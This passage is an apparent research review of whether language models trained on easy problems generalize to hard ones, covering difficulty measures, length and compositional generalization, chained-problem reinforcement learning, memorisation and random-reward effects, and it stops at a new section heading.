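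In *How Hard is Math?*, Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026) also compared human difficulty ratings with the lengths of problems and solutions. They ran six models on 1,000 problems from each of two competition benchmarks, HARP and Omni-MATH. The length of a model's solution accounted for 17.5% of the variation in human ratings on HARP (a correlation of about 0.42), but only 6.4% on Omni-MATH. Whether the model answered correctly accounted for slightly less, 13.5% on HARP and 4.7% on Omni-MATH. The length of the problem statement accounted for about 10% on each benchmark.

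On the hardest problems, human ratings largely stop agreeing with solution length and model accuracy. Helzerman and colleagues collected 360 problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, all rated 7, 8 or 9. Contestants' scores followed the ratings closely, with an absolute correlation of 0.80. Solution length had a correlation of less than 0.10 with the ratings, and the models' accuracy was roughly the same at all three levels. The narrow range of ratings can't fully explain this, because contestants' scores followed the ratings over the same range. The models were small or are now dated, so stronger ones might show a different pattern.

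Solution length is also an imperfect measure of structure, because it depends partly on the writer's knowledge and habits. As Helzerman and colleagues point out, a student who knows the rules of calculus can find a derivative in fewer steps than one who knows only the definition of a derivative. A reasoning model may take more steps than a child to solve 9 + 10 because it checks its answer.

### Difficulty in a model's internal state

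A model might respond to human-rated difficulty in ways that its accuracy doesn't reveal. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* tests, across 60 versions of language models, whether a simple classifier can predict a problem's difficulty label from a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) before the model writes an answer. The best predictions correlated with the labels at 0.88 for the AMC (a set of American school mathematics competitions), 0.81 for programming contests and 0.58 for GSM8K.

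*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) estimated these labels with item response theory and Glicko-2, a rating system of the kind used in chess. Only the GSM8K labels come from language models' results, so they differ from the other labels in both their source and the problems they cover. The results therefore don't establish that models represent human difficulty better than model-derived difficulty, because grade-school word problems may just be harder to tell apart.

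Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, removed this uncertainty by using two labels for the same AMC problems, the difficulty for school students who sat the competition and the model's own success rate. The table gives the correlation between each label and its prediction from activations.

| Model | Difficulty for students | Model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
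| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Human difficulty is therefore easier to predict from the activations than model difficulty, even on the same problems. Part of the gap may come from noisy labels, since the researchers estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from only five attempts per problem. But a clear gap remained for the Qwen models, for which they used 50 attempts.

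A simple method that uses only the words in a problem predicted human difficulty at 0.72 to 0.74, so a model can predict it without a deep understanding of difficulty. Question length predicted human difficulty at just 0.15, so sorting AMC problems by length would give a quite different order from sorting them by how hard students found them.

Human and model difficulty agreed less when the model reasoned more. The correlation between human difficulty and the classifier's predicted success for GPT-OSS-20B fell in magnitude from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort, as the model solved more of the problems that students found hard. The model still wrote longer solutions for those problems, even when it solved them reliably. In this one case, solution length followed human ratings more closely than model errors did.

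Training can also change what the activations contain. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* followed a small Qwen model through reinforcement learning on mathematics. Human-rated difficulty remained about as easy to read from the activations or became easier, while the correlation for the GSM8K labels fell by up to half in some layers. Those labels record the mistakes of other, mostly older models, which may become less relevant as a model improves. This makes model-derived difficulty less suitable for long-running comparisons, because the questions one year's models find hard may not be the ones the next year's models find hard.

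### From agreement to training

Among structural measures, depth in terminal tasks agrees best with human ratings. In competition mathematics, solution length agrees with human ratings moderately on HARP, weakly on Omni-MATH and hardly at all on the Putnam. Question length is a poor substitute in both domains. Neither these studies nor that of Hase and colleagues compares step count with school grade on the same questions.

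In mathematics, the definitions of difficulty therefore differ enough that they could explain the disagreement. They could explain less of it for terminal tasks, because training an agent on tasks that task authors rated easy and testing it on tasks they rated hard would probably also mean going from tasks with few steps to tasks with many.

A correlation can't be used to predict the result of that experiment, because it describes the order of all the problems, while training depends on which ones are in the easy set. If 1,000 sums are ordered from shortest to longest and the ten longest are then moved to the front, the new order still correlates with the old one at 0.94. But the easy set now contains the ten longest sums, and Henry and colleagues' bound suggests that a few long examples can be more useful than a great many short ones, so training on the new easy set could give very different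 results.

Difficulty measures that rank questions in unrelated orders can also lead to the same conclusion about whether training on easy questions works. If examples serve mainly as a cue for a pretrained model, as Hase and colleagues' results with trivial questions suggest, it matters little whether a researcher picks the easy ones by grade, step count or failure rate.

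## Pretrained models tested on longer inputs and deeper chains

If the definition of difficulty explains the disagreement, pretrained language models should fail on longer inputs and deeper chains much as small networks do. Hase and colleagues' step-count results on GSM8K suggest otherwise, with a recovery of about 79%, but the long word problems may differ from the short ones in more than length. Artificial tasks allow better control, and several research groups have used them to train pretrained models on short problems and test them on long ones.

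### Finding and copying tokens

Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, asked whether pretraining removes the limits that theory sets for small transformers. They used retrieval and copying tasks. In retrieval, the model reads a string of tokens followed by a query token from that string, and it must return the token immediately to the right or left of the query token in the string. For the string "k m r t" and the query "m", the answer is "r" if the task asks for the token to the right and "k" if it asks for the one to the left. If the query token occurs more than once, the task specifies whether to use the first or the last occurrence. In copying, the model repeats the whole string, forwards or backwards.

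The length theory of Huang, Yang and colleagues guarantees success on longer strings for any task that a C-RASP program with limited information about position can solve. Veitsman and colleagues worked out which of their own tasks meet this condition and proved that direction makes no difference.

| Task, in either direction | Guaranteed to extend to longer strings? |
|---|---|
| Return the neighbour of a token that occurs once | Yes |
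| Return the neighbour of a token's first occurrence | Yes |
| Return the neighbour of a token's last occurrence | No |
| Copy a string without repeated tokens | Yes |
| Copy a string with repeated tokens | No |

The difference between first and last comes from the order in which these transformers read. At each token, the model can tell whether this is the first occurrence by checking the earlier tokens. It can't tell whether this is the last occurrence, because it can't yet see later tokens. When no tokens repeat, the model copies by looking up which token followed the current one in the input. A repeated token has several successors, so the lookup gives more than one candidate.

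Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on strings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. They shifted the position numbers at random during training so that training covered every position used in the test. Accuracy stayed perfect on every task with a guarantee and fell on every task without one, so pretraining did not change which tasks generalized to longer strings.

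Compounding errors can't explain the retrieval failures, because the answer is a single token. Copying 200 tokens gives 200 chances to make an error, but the same model copied strings without repeats perfectly at those lengths. A shortage of training examples is also an unlikely cause. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports that ten times as much training data did not change which rules transformers could extend from 50 symbols to 500.

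Veitsman and colleagues did not train a model on the longer strings, so the SGR can't be computed for tasks with imperfect scores. For tasks with perfect scores, the SGR is at least 100% if training on the longer strings helps at all, because no model can score above 100%.

### What larger models do without fine-tuning

Veitsman and colleagues also tested Llama and Qwen models of up to 70 billion parameters, with five solved examples in the prompt. On strings of 10 to 50 tokens, the results did not follow the theory. The models copied strings with repeats almost perfectly but were poor at finding the neighbour of a first occurrence, a task the theory counts as learnable. The examples could be as long as the test string, and pretraining text contains far longer passages, so this experiment does not test easy-to-hard generalization.

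All the models were better at copying forwards than backwards. The likely cause is the balance between two kinds of attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. Induction heads find an earlier copy of the current token and retrieve the token after it, which helps predict ordinary text. Anti-induction heads retrieve the token before it. Disabling the induction heads made forward copying collapse but barely changed backward copying, and disabling the anti-induction heads had the opposite effect. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads and largely removed the difference between directions. This fine-tuning is close to elicitation, because the model already had a weak version of the mechanism.

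The limit on repeated tokens did show up in the large models when the text was longer. The models had to copy about 500 tokens of scrambled Latin filler text, which they are unlikely to have seen before. When a plausible copy went wrong, the error almost always began at a token with more than one possible successor in the text. If errors had been equally likely at every token, more of them would have begun at tokens with only one successor. The models therefore had the specific weakness the theory predicts, but it caused occasional errors rather than a general failure to copy.

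The fine-tuning evidence comes from one model with an old design, which uses a separate encoding for each position. The theorem covers this type of encoding, but most current models use rotary encodings, for which the link between theory and results is only empirical.

### More pretraining, longer sums

More pretraining did help in experiments that Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Extrapolation by Association*. They used copies of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, saved between 160,000 and 2.56 million steps into pretraining. They fine-tuned each copy on short versions of two tasks and tested it on longer ones. The tasks were adding two numbers with their digits written in reverse, and finding the shortest path through a maze given as a list of connections. Later copies handled longer sums and larger mazes better.

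This is good evidence for the pretraining explanation because the definition of difficulty and the network stay the same while the amount of pretraining changes. Memorised answers are an unlikely cause, because the model scored close to zero on the sums before fine-tuning and the tokens that stood for places in the maze were new to it. SGR can't be computed, because Cai and colleagues present the results as curves and have no comparison model trained on hard examples. The curves alone also don't separate compounding from a failure to apply the rule.

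Their experiments on small networks suggest how pretraining might help. A six-layer transformer trained from scratch on sums of up to 16 digits failed on longer ones. When it was also trained on two related tasks at up to 32 digits (adding without carrying, and marking where carries occur), it could often add 32-digit numbers as well. Training on an unrelated task at the same length, copying the first number, didn't help, so exposure to long inputs was not enough. The benefit also varied noticeably between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

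These findings seem to conflict with those of Veitsman and colleagues, since addition and the copying of arbitrary strings both lie outside the class of tasks for which length generalization is guaranteed. Writing the digits in reverse shouldn't change that, because the model must still match up the digits of two numbers. But the guarantee concerns all sufficiently long inputs, and a model without it may still generalize from 16 digits to 32. In the joint training, the model could often handle the main task up to the same length as the longer related task. Cai and colleagues measured improvement over a limited range, whereas Veitsman and colleagues counted a single error at up to twice the training length as failure to learn the rule, so one model could produce both results.

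Pretraining may therefore extend the range of a skill without teaching a rule that works at every length. Fine-tuning the same SmolLM copies to find first and last occurrences would test this. If later copies improved equally on both tasks, the theoretical distinction would matter less in practice than the GPT-2 results suggest.

Other comparisons also find a partial benefit:

- *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (2022) compares the pretrained language model BERT with the same network started from random weights, on chains of variable assignments. The pretrained network did much better, but a random network caught up once its attention heads started out imitating patterns found in the pretrained one. Part of the benefit was a useful way of moving information around, which has little to do with having seen the answers.
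- *To Think or Not to Think* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B on tasks whose examples each had four input words. Accuracy tended to fall when examples had more words, but it stayed closer to its original level than in networks trained from scratch on similar tasks.
- *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) covers a case where the experimenters controlled the pretraining data. Models that had seen only five- and six-character strings scored 0% on seven-character ones, and reinforcement learning did not change that. It helped once pretraining had included some seven-character strings, and most when they made up 12.5% of the data.

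### Combining facts the model already knows

A model can fail a question with many parts because it doesn't know one of them. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) rules out this cause first. Its 390 questions require combining historical dates, for example by ranking the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War. A question counts only if the model gives each date consistently across several wordings and answers each sub-question correctly on its own.

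The paper calls the number of facts "depth", but the dates don't depend on one another, so this is closer to a step count. The levels are also coarse, because the analysis groups seven-fact questions with depth 4, nine-fact questions with depth 6 and eleven-fact questions with depth 8.

Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different sets of depths, with either a light or a heavy training budget. The table shows the share of qualifying questions each version answered correctly.

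| Depths in training | Budget | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.2% | 21.1% | 18.9% |
| 2 and 4 | Light | 75.5% | 40.5% | 25.8% |
| 2, 4 and 6 | Light | 75.9% | 47.6% | 23.1% |
| 2, 4 and 6 | Heavy | 91.5% | 72.1% | 28.1% |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | Heavy | 92.2% | 79.4% | 64.0% |

Training on depths 2 and 4 raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points at depth 6 and 7 at depth 8. The study has hard-trained comparisons, so SGR can be computed for two cases. At depth 6, with the light budget, it is

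(40.5 − 21.1) / (47.6 − 21.1) = 73%.

At depth 8, with the heavy budget, the model trained on depths up to 6 gives

(28.1 − 18.9) / (64.0 − 18.9) = 20%.

The higher figure may overstate the benefit of easy training. After light training on depth 6, the model got more than half of those questions wrong. The heavy budget did far better, but Yu and colleagues did not run it on depths 2 and 4 alone. The samples are also small, with only 38 questions qualifying at depth 6 and 37 at depth 8 before training, so a seven-point gain at depth 8 is two or three questions. The depth-8 contrast is much larger, at 36 points.

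Compounding errors explain little of that contrast. If each fact counts as one step, the heavily trained model without depth 8 has an implied accuracy of about 0.947 per fact at depth 6. At that accuracy, it would answer about 65% of the depth-8 questions correctly, but it scored 28%. The model trained on depth 8 scored 64%. Most of the shortfall is therefore a failure to apply a skill beyond the trained depths, even though the model trained without depth 8 had learned every fact involved.

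Step count alone doesn't determine how hard these questions are. At depth 4, another model, Qwen3-8B, failed 38.5% of questions about which events came after a given one but 92.9% of ranking questions. Each figure is based on only about a dozen questions.

Failure rates also depend on how much reasoning a model may write. The standard prompt asked for at most four short sentences. When Qwen3-8B could reason at length, its failure rate was 29% at depth 4, 19% at depth 6 and 23% at depth 8, compared with a rise from 57% to 92% without long reasoning. These samples are also small, but they suggest that part of the apparent limit on depth is a limit on how much reasoning the model can write. Yu and colleagues did not report results for their depth-trained models with long reasoning, so it is unclear whether training on shallow questions would still transfer so weakly.

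### Number puzzles with more numbers

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 3 and 8 can reach 22 with 8 × 3 − 2. The models trained on puzzles with three or four numbers and were tested on puzzles with five or six. The results below are for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

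| Numbers in the puzzle | Correct per attempt | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (trained) | 100% | 100% |
| 4 (trained) | 82% | 93% |
| 5 | 36% | 68% |
| 6 | 10% | 41% |

Larger models did slightly better, solving 75% of five-number puzzles and 45% of six-number puzzles when one correct answer in 32 attempts was enough. By the same measure, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 2% and 1% before training. Training improved the results, but whether the improvement counts as success depends on which column of results is used.

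Park and colleagues didn't train a model on five- or six-number puzzles, so the exact SGR is unknown. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, so we can calculate a minimum. With a single attempt per puzzle, the SGR is at least 36% for five numbers and 10% for six. With 32 attempts, it is at least 67% and 40%. If training on five-number puzzles reached 82% accuracy, as the model did on four-number puzzles, the single-attempt SGR for five numbers would be 44%.

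Accuracy falls far more steeply than it would if errors only compounded across operations. A puzzle with n numbers needs n − 1 operations, so 82% accuracy on four numbers implies about 94% accuracy per operation and about 72% on six numbers. But Countdown also requires a search, so a model could do every calculation correctly and still not find a solution. There are 96 distinct solution patterns for four numbers and 3,494 for six, before counting the ways to arrange the numbers.

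The errors are also concentrated in particular puzzles. If the model had the same 10% chance of solving every six-number puzzle on each attempt, it would solve about 97% of them at least once in 32 independent tries. It actually solved 41%, so more than half of the puzzles were nearly or completely impossible for it, while it solved others fairly often.

The shape of the solution accounts for some of this. With four numbers, every solution has three operations, but (A + B) ÷ (C + D) has a depth of two and A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) has a depth of three. When the main operation was division, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 88% of the time with balanced patterns, 77% with unbalanced patterns whose longer part came first, and 61% with those whose longer part came last. Park and colleagues think the last kind is hard because the model must write the division sign before it has worked out what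 to divide by. When they had a model write each operation before both of its inputs, the difference between the two unbalanced shapes mostly disappeared, but balanced patterns were still easier. Depth therefore matters here even when the number of steps is fixed, but so does notation, which neither depth nor step count captures.

The choice of easy puzzles for training also matters, and a set can evidently be too easy to teach the skill at all. None of the three runs trained only on three-number puzzles got past collecting a small reward for correct formatting, while all three runs trained only on four-number puzzles did. Removing the patterns in which a subtraction or division comes before a long second part also made all three runs fail.

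The training method also had a large effect. After supervised training on correct expressions, the model solved 33% of five-number puzzles within 32 attempts, about half the rate after reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same starting model, puzzle sizes and definition of difficulty.

### From single operations to combined tasks

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that has mastered individual operations can carry out a sequence of them on data structures such as lists and search trees. A single-operation task might be to insert 4 at a given position in the list 1, 2, 3. A combined task requires several insertions and deletions in a row, and only the final result is scored.

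They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on either single operations or combined tasks, at lengths of 5 to 10, and tested it at lengths of up to 30. In combined tasks, length sets both the starting size of the structure and the number of operations. Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations but did not reliably carry over to combined tasks. Training on combined tasks improved both. The gap was widest when the work split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. On those tasks, the scores of models trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero as length increased, and even models trained on combined tasks got much worse.

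At lengths of 5 to 10, the model trained on combined tasks serves as the hard-trained comparison for the model trained on single operations. The results are plotted as curves, so SGR can't be computed exactly, but it must be low wherever single-operation training gave little or no gain over the original model. At length 30 there is no hard-trained comparison, because neither model was trained on problems that long.

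He and colleagues explain the result with a bound on the failure rate in combined tasks:

failure rate ≤ C × ε.

Here ε is the error rate on single operations, and C is the coverage factor, which grows when combined tasks lead to situations that are rare in single-operation training. Under the paper's assumptions, C is at least the number of steps.

An example adapted from their proof shows how coverage differs from ordinary compounding of errors. Suppose the combined task is to insert the numbers 1 to 10 into an empty list, in order. A model practises the ten insertions separately and always gets the first nine right and the tenth wrong. It fails every combined task, because each one includes the tenth insertion. If errors were independent, its 90% accuracy on single insertions would let it complete about 35% of the combined tasks (0.9^10). A low score on long problems can therefore come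 from one untrained situation that every long problem contains.

Accuracy on sequences of one repeated operation also fell with length, as it would if errors compounded. But single-operation training helped even less on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, which suggests that the model had not learned to switch between operations. The experiments do not measure how much of the loss comes from each source.

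This kind of failure may occur even when the steps don't depend on each other. In a small test of software tool calls, training on requests that needed one call transferred poorly to requests that needed several, such as looking up the weather in different cities. Those calls can run in parallel, so the requests have more steps but little extra depth.

Similar results appear in mathematics. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on individual skills above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills together. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts worked only if earlier training had included two-part examples. A little practice at combining parts may therefore be enough for reinforcement learning to work on longer problems. The paper notes that its result is in tension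 with a 2025 study by Yuan and others, in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had.

### When hard training teaches something new

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy on the hard problems | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veitsman and colleagues | Up to 100 tokens | 101–200 tokens | Perfect on six tasks, lower on four | At least 100% on the six |
| Cai and colleagues | Short sums and mazes | Longer sums, larger mazes | Rises with pretraining | Unknown |
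| Yu and colleagues, light budget | Depths 2 and 4 | Depth 6 | 40.5% | 73% |
| Yu and colleagues, heavy budget | Depths 2, 4 and 6 | Depth 8 | 28.1% | 20% |
| Park and colleagues | 3 and 4 numbers | 5 numbers | 36% per attempt | At least 36% |
| Park and colleagues | 3 and 4 numbers | 6 numbers | 10% per attempt | At least 10% |
| He and colleagues | Single operations | Combined tasks | Little or no gain in many cases | Low in those cases |

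In every row, the model is pretrained and difficulty is structural, yet transfer ranges from perfect to almost none. Calling a problem structurally hard therefore doesn't predict the result, just as it didn't for networks trained from scratch. Pretraining doesn't predict it either. It helped SmolLM generalize further on sums and mazes, but pretrained GPT-2 still couldn't reliably find a token's last occurrence in longer strings.

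The gain from hard training may be a better guide to how well easy training will work. In Hase and colleagues' test on college questions, training on hard examples raised accuracy by only 5 points, and training on easy ones recovered 97% of that gain. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, hard training added 27 points at depth 6 and 45 at depth 8, and easy training recovered 73% and 20% of those gains. Three cases from such different experiments can't establish a trend, but we would expect this pattern if easy data is good at eliciting a skill and poor at teaching one. When the model already has the skill, hard data has little left to add, so easy data can match it.

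On this reading, pretraining explains more of the evidence than the definition of difficulty does, but only for skills the model learned in pretraining. The definition could still matter indirectly if long artificial problems are more likely than college questions to need something the model has never practised. We can't tell from these experiments, because their problems weren't also sorted by how hard people find them.

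## Training on longer chains and testing on problems people find harder

Two studies from October 2025 train models on structural difficulty and test them on human-rated difficulty. Both link short mathematics problems into chains, train a model on the chains with reinforcement learning, and then test it on single competition problems. If training on long chains of easy problems helps with problems that people find hard, the two kinds of difficulty must share something a model can learn. These experiments test the effect of training directly, whereas the correlation between depth and human ratings on terminal tasks does not.

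### Chains of grade-school problems

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, built their chains from GSM8K problems, with each problem after the first using the previous answer as one of its numbers. In one example, a babysitter who earns $12 an hour works for 50 minutes and makes $10. The next problem sets the price of a wallet at ten times that answer and asks how much more money a girl needs to buy it ($5). The last problem uses that 5 as the number of pages in a letter and asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends such a letter to each of two friends twice a week (1,040). Training rewards the model only if the last answer is right. Each added problem makes the chain deeper, but every problem stays at grade-school level.

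Training started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions, and had five stages. The first stage was ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems, and the last used chains of five. Each stage took 200 steps on 200 examples, and each stage after the first continued from the previous stage's model.

Lengthening the chains gradually keeps the reward informative. The original model solved 3.6% of five-problem chains. In training, the model attempts each chain 16 times, so if all chains were equally hard, it would solve about 44% of them at least once. After training on chains of up to four problems, the model solved 9.2%, which raises that figure to about 79%. In a simplified model of training, Motwani and colleagues prove that the number of attempts needed per update grows exponentially with chain length when training uses only full-length chains, but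 linearly when the chains lengthen in stages.

The table shows accuracy on new chains. The three comparison runs used as much computing power as the staged run.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems | 8 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Five-problem chains only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
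| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stages from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

Compounding doesn't explain the original model's trouble with chains. At 82.8% per problem, it should have solved about 69% of pairs, but it solved 35%. Motwani and colleagues therefore write the probability of getting the first j problems right as

s_j = p × σ_j × s_(j−1),

where p is accuracy on a single problem and σ_j is the extra reliability needed to carry results as far as problem j. From the table, σ_2 rose from 0.51 to 0.79 with staged training, while p rose only from 0.83 to 0.86. One untrained answer shows what σ measures: the model correctly worked out a cost of $20, then started the next problem with 5 gallons of root beer instead of 20. But σ also absorbs anything else that makes a linked problem harder than the original, such as awkward new numbers or the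 unfamiliar instruction to substitute an answer.

### Scores on competition mathematics

Motwani and colleagues tested every stage on problems outside the training data. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, and AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students, with 30 problems a year. The two GSM-Symbolic tests add one clause (P1) or two (P2) to grade-school problems, so they test structural difficulty.

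| Longest chain in training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro maths | GSM-Symbolic P1 | GSM-Symbolic P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 5.1% | 1.8% | 58.5% | 67.1% | 43.1% |
| 1 (ordinary training) | 66.2% | 6.9% | 2.7% | 60.6% | 71.4% | 47.6% |
| 2 | 67.0% | 7.2% | 1.3% | 59.7% | 72.9% | 50.8% |
| 3 | 66.8% | 5.7% | 1.7% | 61.2% | 70.7% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 68.4% | 10.0% | 2.6% | 60.9% | 72.2% | 51.9% |
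| 5 | 69.2% | 10.5% | 3.0% | 61.2% | 73.3% | 52.0% |

The paper emphasises that the AIME 2024 score doubled, from about 1.5 to 3.2 problems out of 30, averaged over 32 attempts. After the final stage, the model scored 3.6 points higher than with ordinary training on AIME 2024, 0.3 higher on AIME 2025 and 3 higher on MATH-500. The MATH-500 gain amounts to 15 problems, and each score on that test has a standard error of about two points. The largest gain over ordinary training was on GSM-Symbolic P2, where problems are made harder in much the same way as in the chains.

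The final model also trained for five times as many steps as the ordinary model in this table. Motwani and colleagues matched computing power for the chain tests but don't report competition scores for the matched runs, so some of the extra gain could come from more training of any kind.

They offer one piece of evidence that depth connects the two kinds of problem. They found an average depth of 4.0 for GSM8K and 7.1 for AIME 2024. The AIME problems that only the trained model solved had an average depth of 10.3, against 6.8 for those the original model solved. We would expect this difference if both kinds of problem relied on a shared skill in deep reasoning, but the last two averages appear to come from only three and four problems, respectively.

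Results from two other models gave weaker support. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 13% of two-problem chains after ordinary training and 35% after training on chains of up to three, but its average AIME score rose only from 2.9% to 3.2%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 31.4% on four-problem chains after training on chains of MATH problems, against 29.0% after ordinary training, but chain training gave it no advantage on GSM-Symbolic P2.

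### Chains of competition problems

*R-HORIZON* (2025) uses a stronger model and builds its chains from harder problems. The model is R1-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on solutions written by its larger reasoning model, R1. The experiment tests whether training on linked problems adds anything to practising them one at a time. It doesn't test generalization from problems people rate as easy to ones they rate as hard, because the training problems come from Skywork-OR1, a collection that already includes competition mathematics.

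To link two problems, the researchers replaced a number in the later one with a formula based on the earlier answer. For example, if the earlier answer was 809 and the later problem used the number 4, they replaced the 4 with "answer minus 805". The later problem's answer therefore stayed the same. The reward again depended only on the last answer.

| Test | Before training | Single problems | Chains of 2 | Chains of 4 |
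|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, single | 93.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% | 94.6% |
| AIME 2024, single | 48.3% | 57.9% | 65.4% | 62.9% |
| AIME 2025, single | 33.3% | 47.9% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| AMC 2023, single | 90.2% | 95.9% | 94.1% | 91.9% |
| MATH-500, chains of 8 | 11.8% | 8.4% | 21.4% | 50.6% |
| AIME 2024, chains of 2 | 16.4% | 16.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| AIME 2025, chains of 2 | 3.5% | 5.1% | 10.0% | 8.1% |
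| AMC 2023, chains of 2 | 48.8% | 55.0% | 80.6% | 79.1% |

Chained training clearly improved performance on chains. On single problems, the researchers highlight a gain of 7.5 points over ordinary training on AIME 2024, but training on chains of two gained only 1.7 points on AIME 2025 and lost slightly on MATH-500 and AMC. Averaged over the four tests, chains of two beat ordinary training by 1.8 points, while chains of four did 0.6 points worse than ordinary training and a mixture of lengths did 1.5 points worse. If long chains and hard single problems required the same skill, the models that improved most on chains should also have improved most on single problems.

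### Longer answers, memorised questions and elicitation

Longer answers could explain some of the gain in *h1*. The limit on answer length rose from 768 tokens for single problems to 1,536 for chains of four or five, so the chain-trained model had practised writing longer answers. *R-HORIZON* largely rules this out for its own results, because every run had the same limit of 40,000 tokens and the models ended training with answers of similar length. When given several problems at once, its chain-trained model wrote less than the one trained on single problems.

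Memorisation is harder to rule out. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also did so for 20% of AIME 2024 questions, but for none from AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's release. R1-Qwen-7B is derived from that model. In both chain studies, the advantage over ordinary training was larger on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but the model in *h1* scored so low on AIME 2025 that a real improvement might not have shown up there.

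The chains in *R-HORIZON* have a related weakness. Because each linked problem keeps its original answer, a model that remembers the problem can answer it without solving the one before. The researchers found that models often got later problems right after getting earlier ones wrong, and they suspect memorisation. Their test scores count a chain only if every answer is right, which limits the effect on the scores. Motwani and colleagues avoided this weakness in their GSM8K chains by recalculating each answer.

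They also tested the chain-trained model on puzzles from ReasoningGym, which generates new ones automatically. Chain training raised accuracy on propositional logic from 22.9% to 47.1%, while ordinary training lowered it to 12.4%. Because the puzzles were new, memorised answers can't explain that difference. The results suggest that practice on chains can help with other kinds of reasoning, although geometry scores fell slightly and nobody had rated how hard the puzzles were for people.

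The remaining alternative is that training only elicited abilities the original model already had. On chains of six to eight problems, the model trained in *h1* solved more than the original even when both had 128 attempts, whereas ordinary training brought no lasting advantage. Motwani and colleagues conclude that their method teaches new abilities. The result is reasonable evidence of that for chains, but they report no such test for AIME, where the original model might already have been able to solve the extra problems occasionally.

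Neither study trained a model on equally long lists of unrelated problems, so the benefit could come from the higher step count rather than the greater depth.

### Rewards that contain no information

Elicitation can produce large gains in this family of models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, and rewarding only wrong answers added 24.1. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3, but on AIME 2025 the gains from uninformative rewards largely disappeared. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

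With random rewards, the average push towards any answer should be zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. In their set-up, the limit is 20% of the current probability. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, but one at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible. Clipping therefore restricts increases for unlikely tokens more than for likely ones, and training tends to reinforce what the model already does. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its solutions, without running it, and is right more often when it does. The share of solutions containing code rose from 65% to over 90%.

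Wu and colleagues blame memorisation instead. When they used newly generated arithmetic expressions, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. But random rewards also help models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the researchers saw the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Memorised test questions seem unlikely to explain a gain that depends on that instruction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the cause as unsettled because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

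A few extra points on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 in the chain experiments are therefore weak evidence of a newly learned skill, because a Qwen model can gain far more from rewards that teach it nothing. The worry is smaller for *h1*, which starts from an Instruct model. Shao and colleagues found that two larger Qwen Instruct models barely improved under any reward, even correct ones, but they did not test the three-billion-parameter version. Neither chain study ran a proper control, which would use the same chains, stages and length limits but assign rewards at random. If AIME scores rose as much under that control, solving the chains correctly would not be the cause.

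Comparing training on chains with ordinary training on single problems partly helps to separate a shared skill from existing habits, since both kinds of training should bring out those habits. In *R-HORIZON*, training on single problems added 14.6 points on AIME 2025, and training on chains of two added 16.3. Most of the improvement from chains is therefore not evidence for or against a shared skill.

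### From hard single problems to chains
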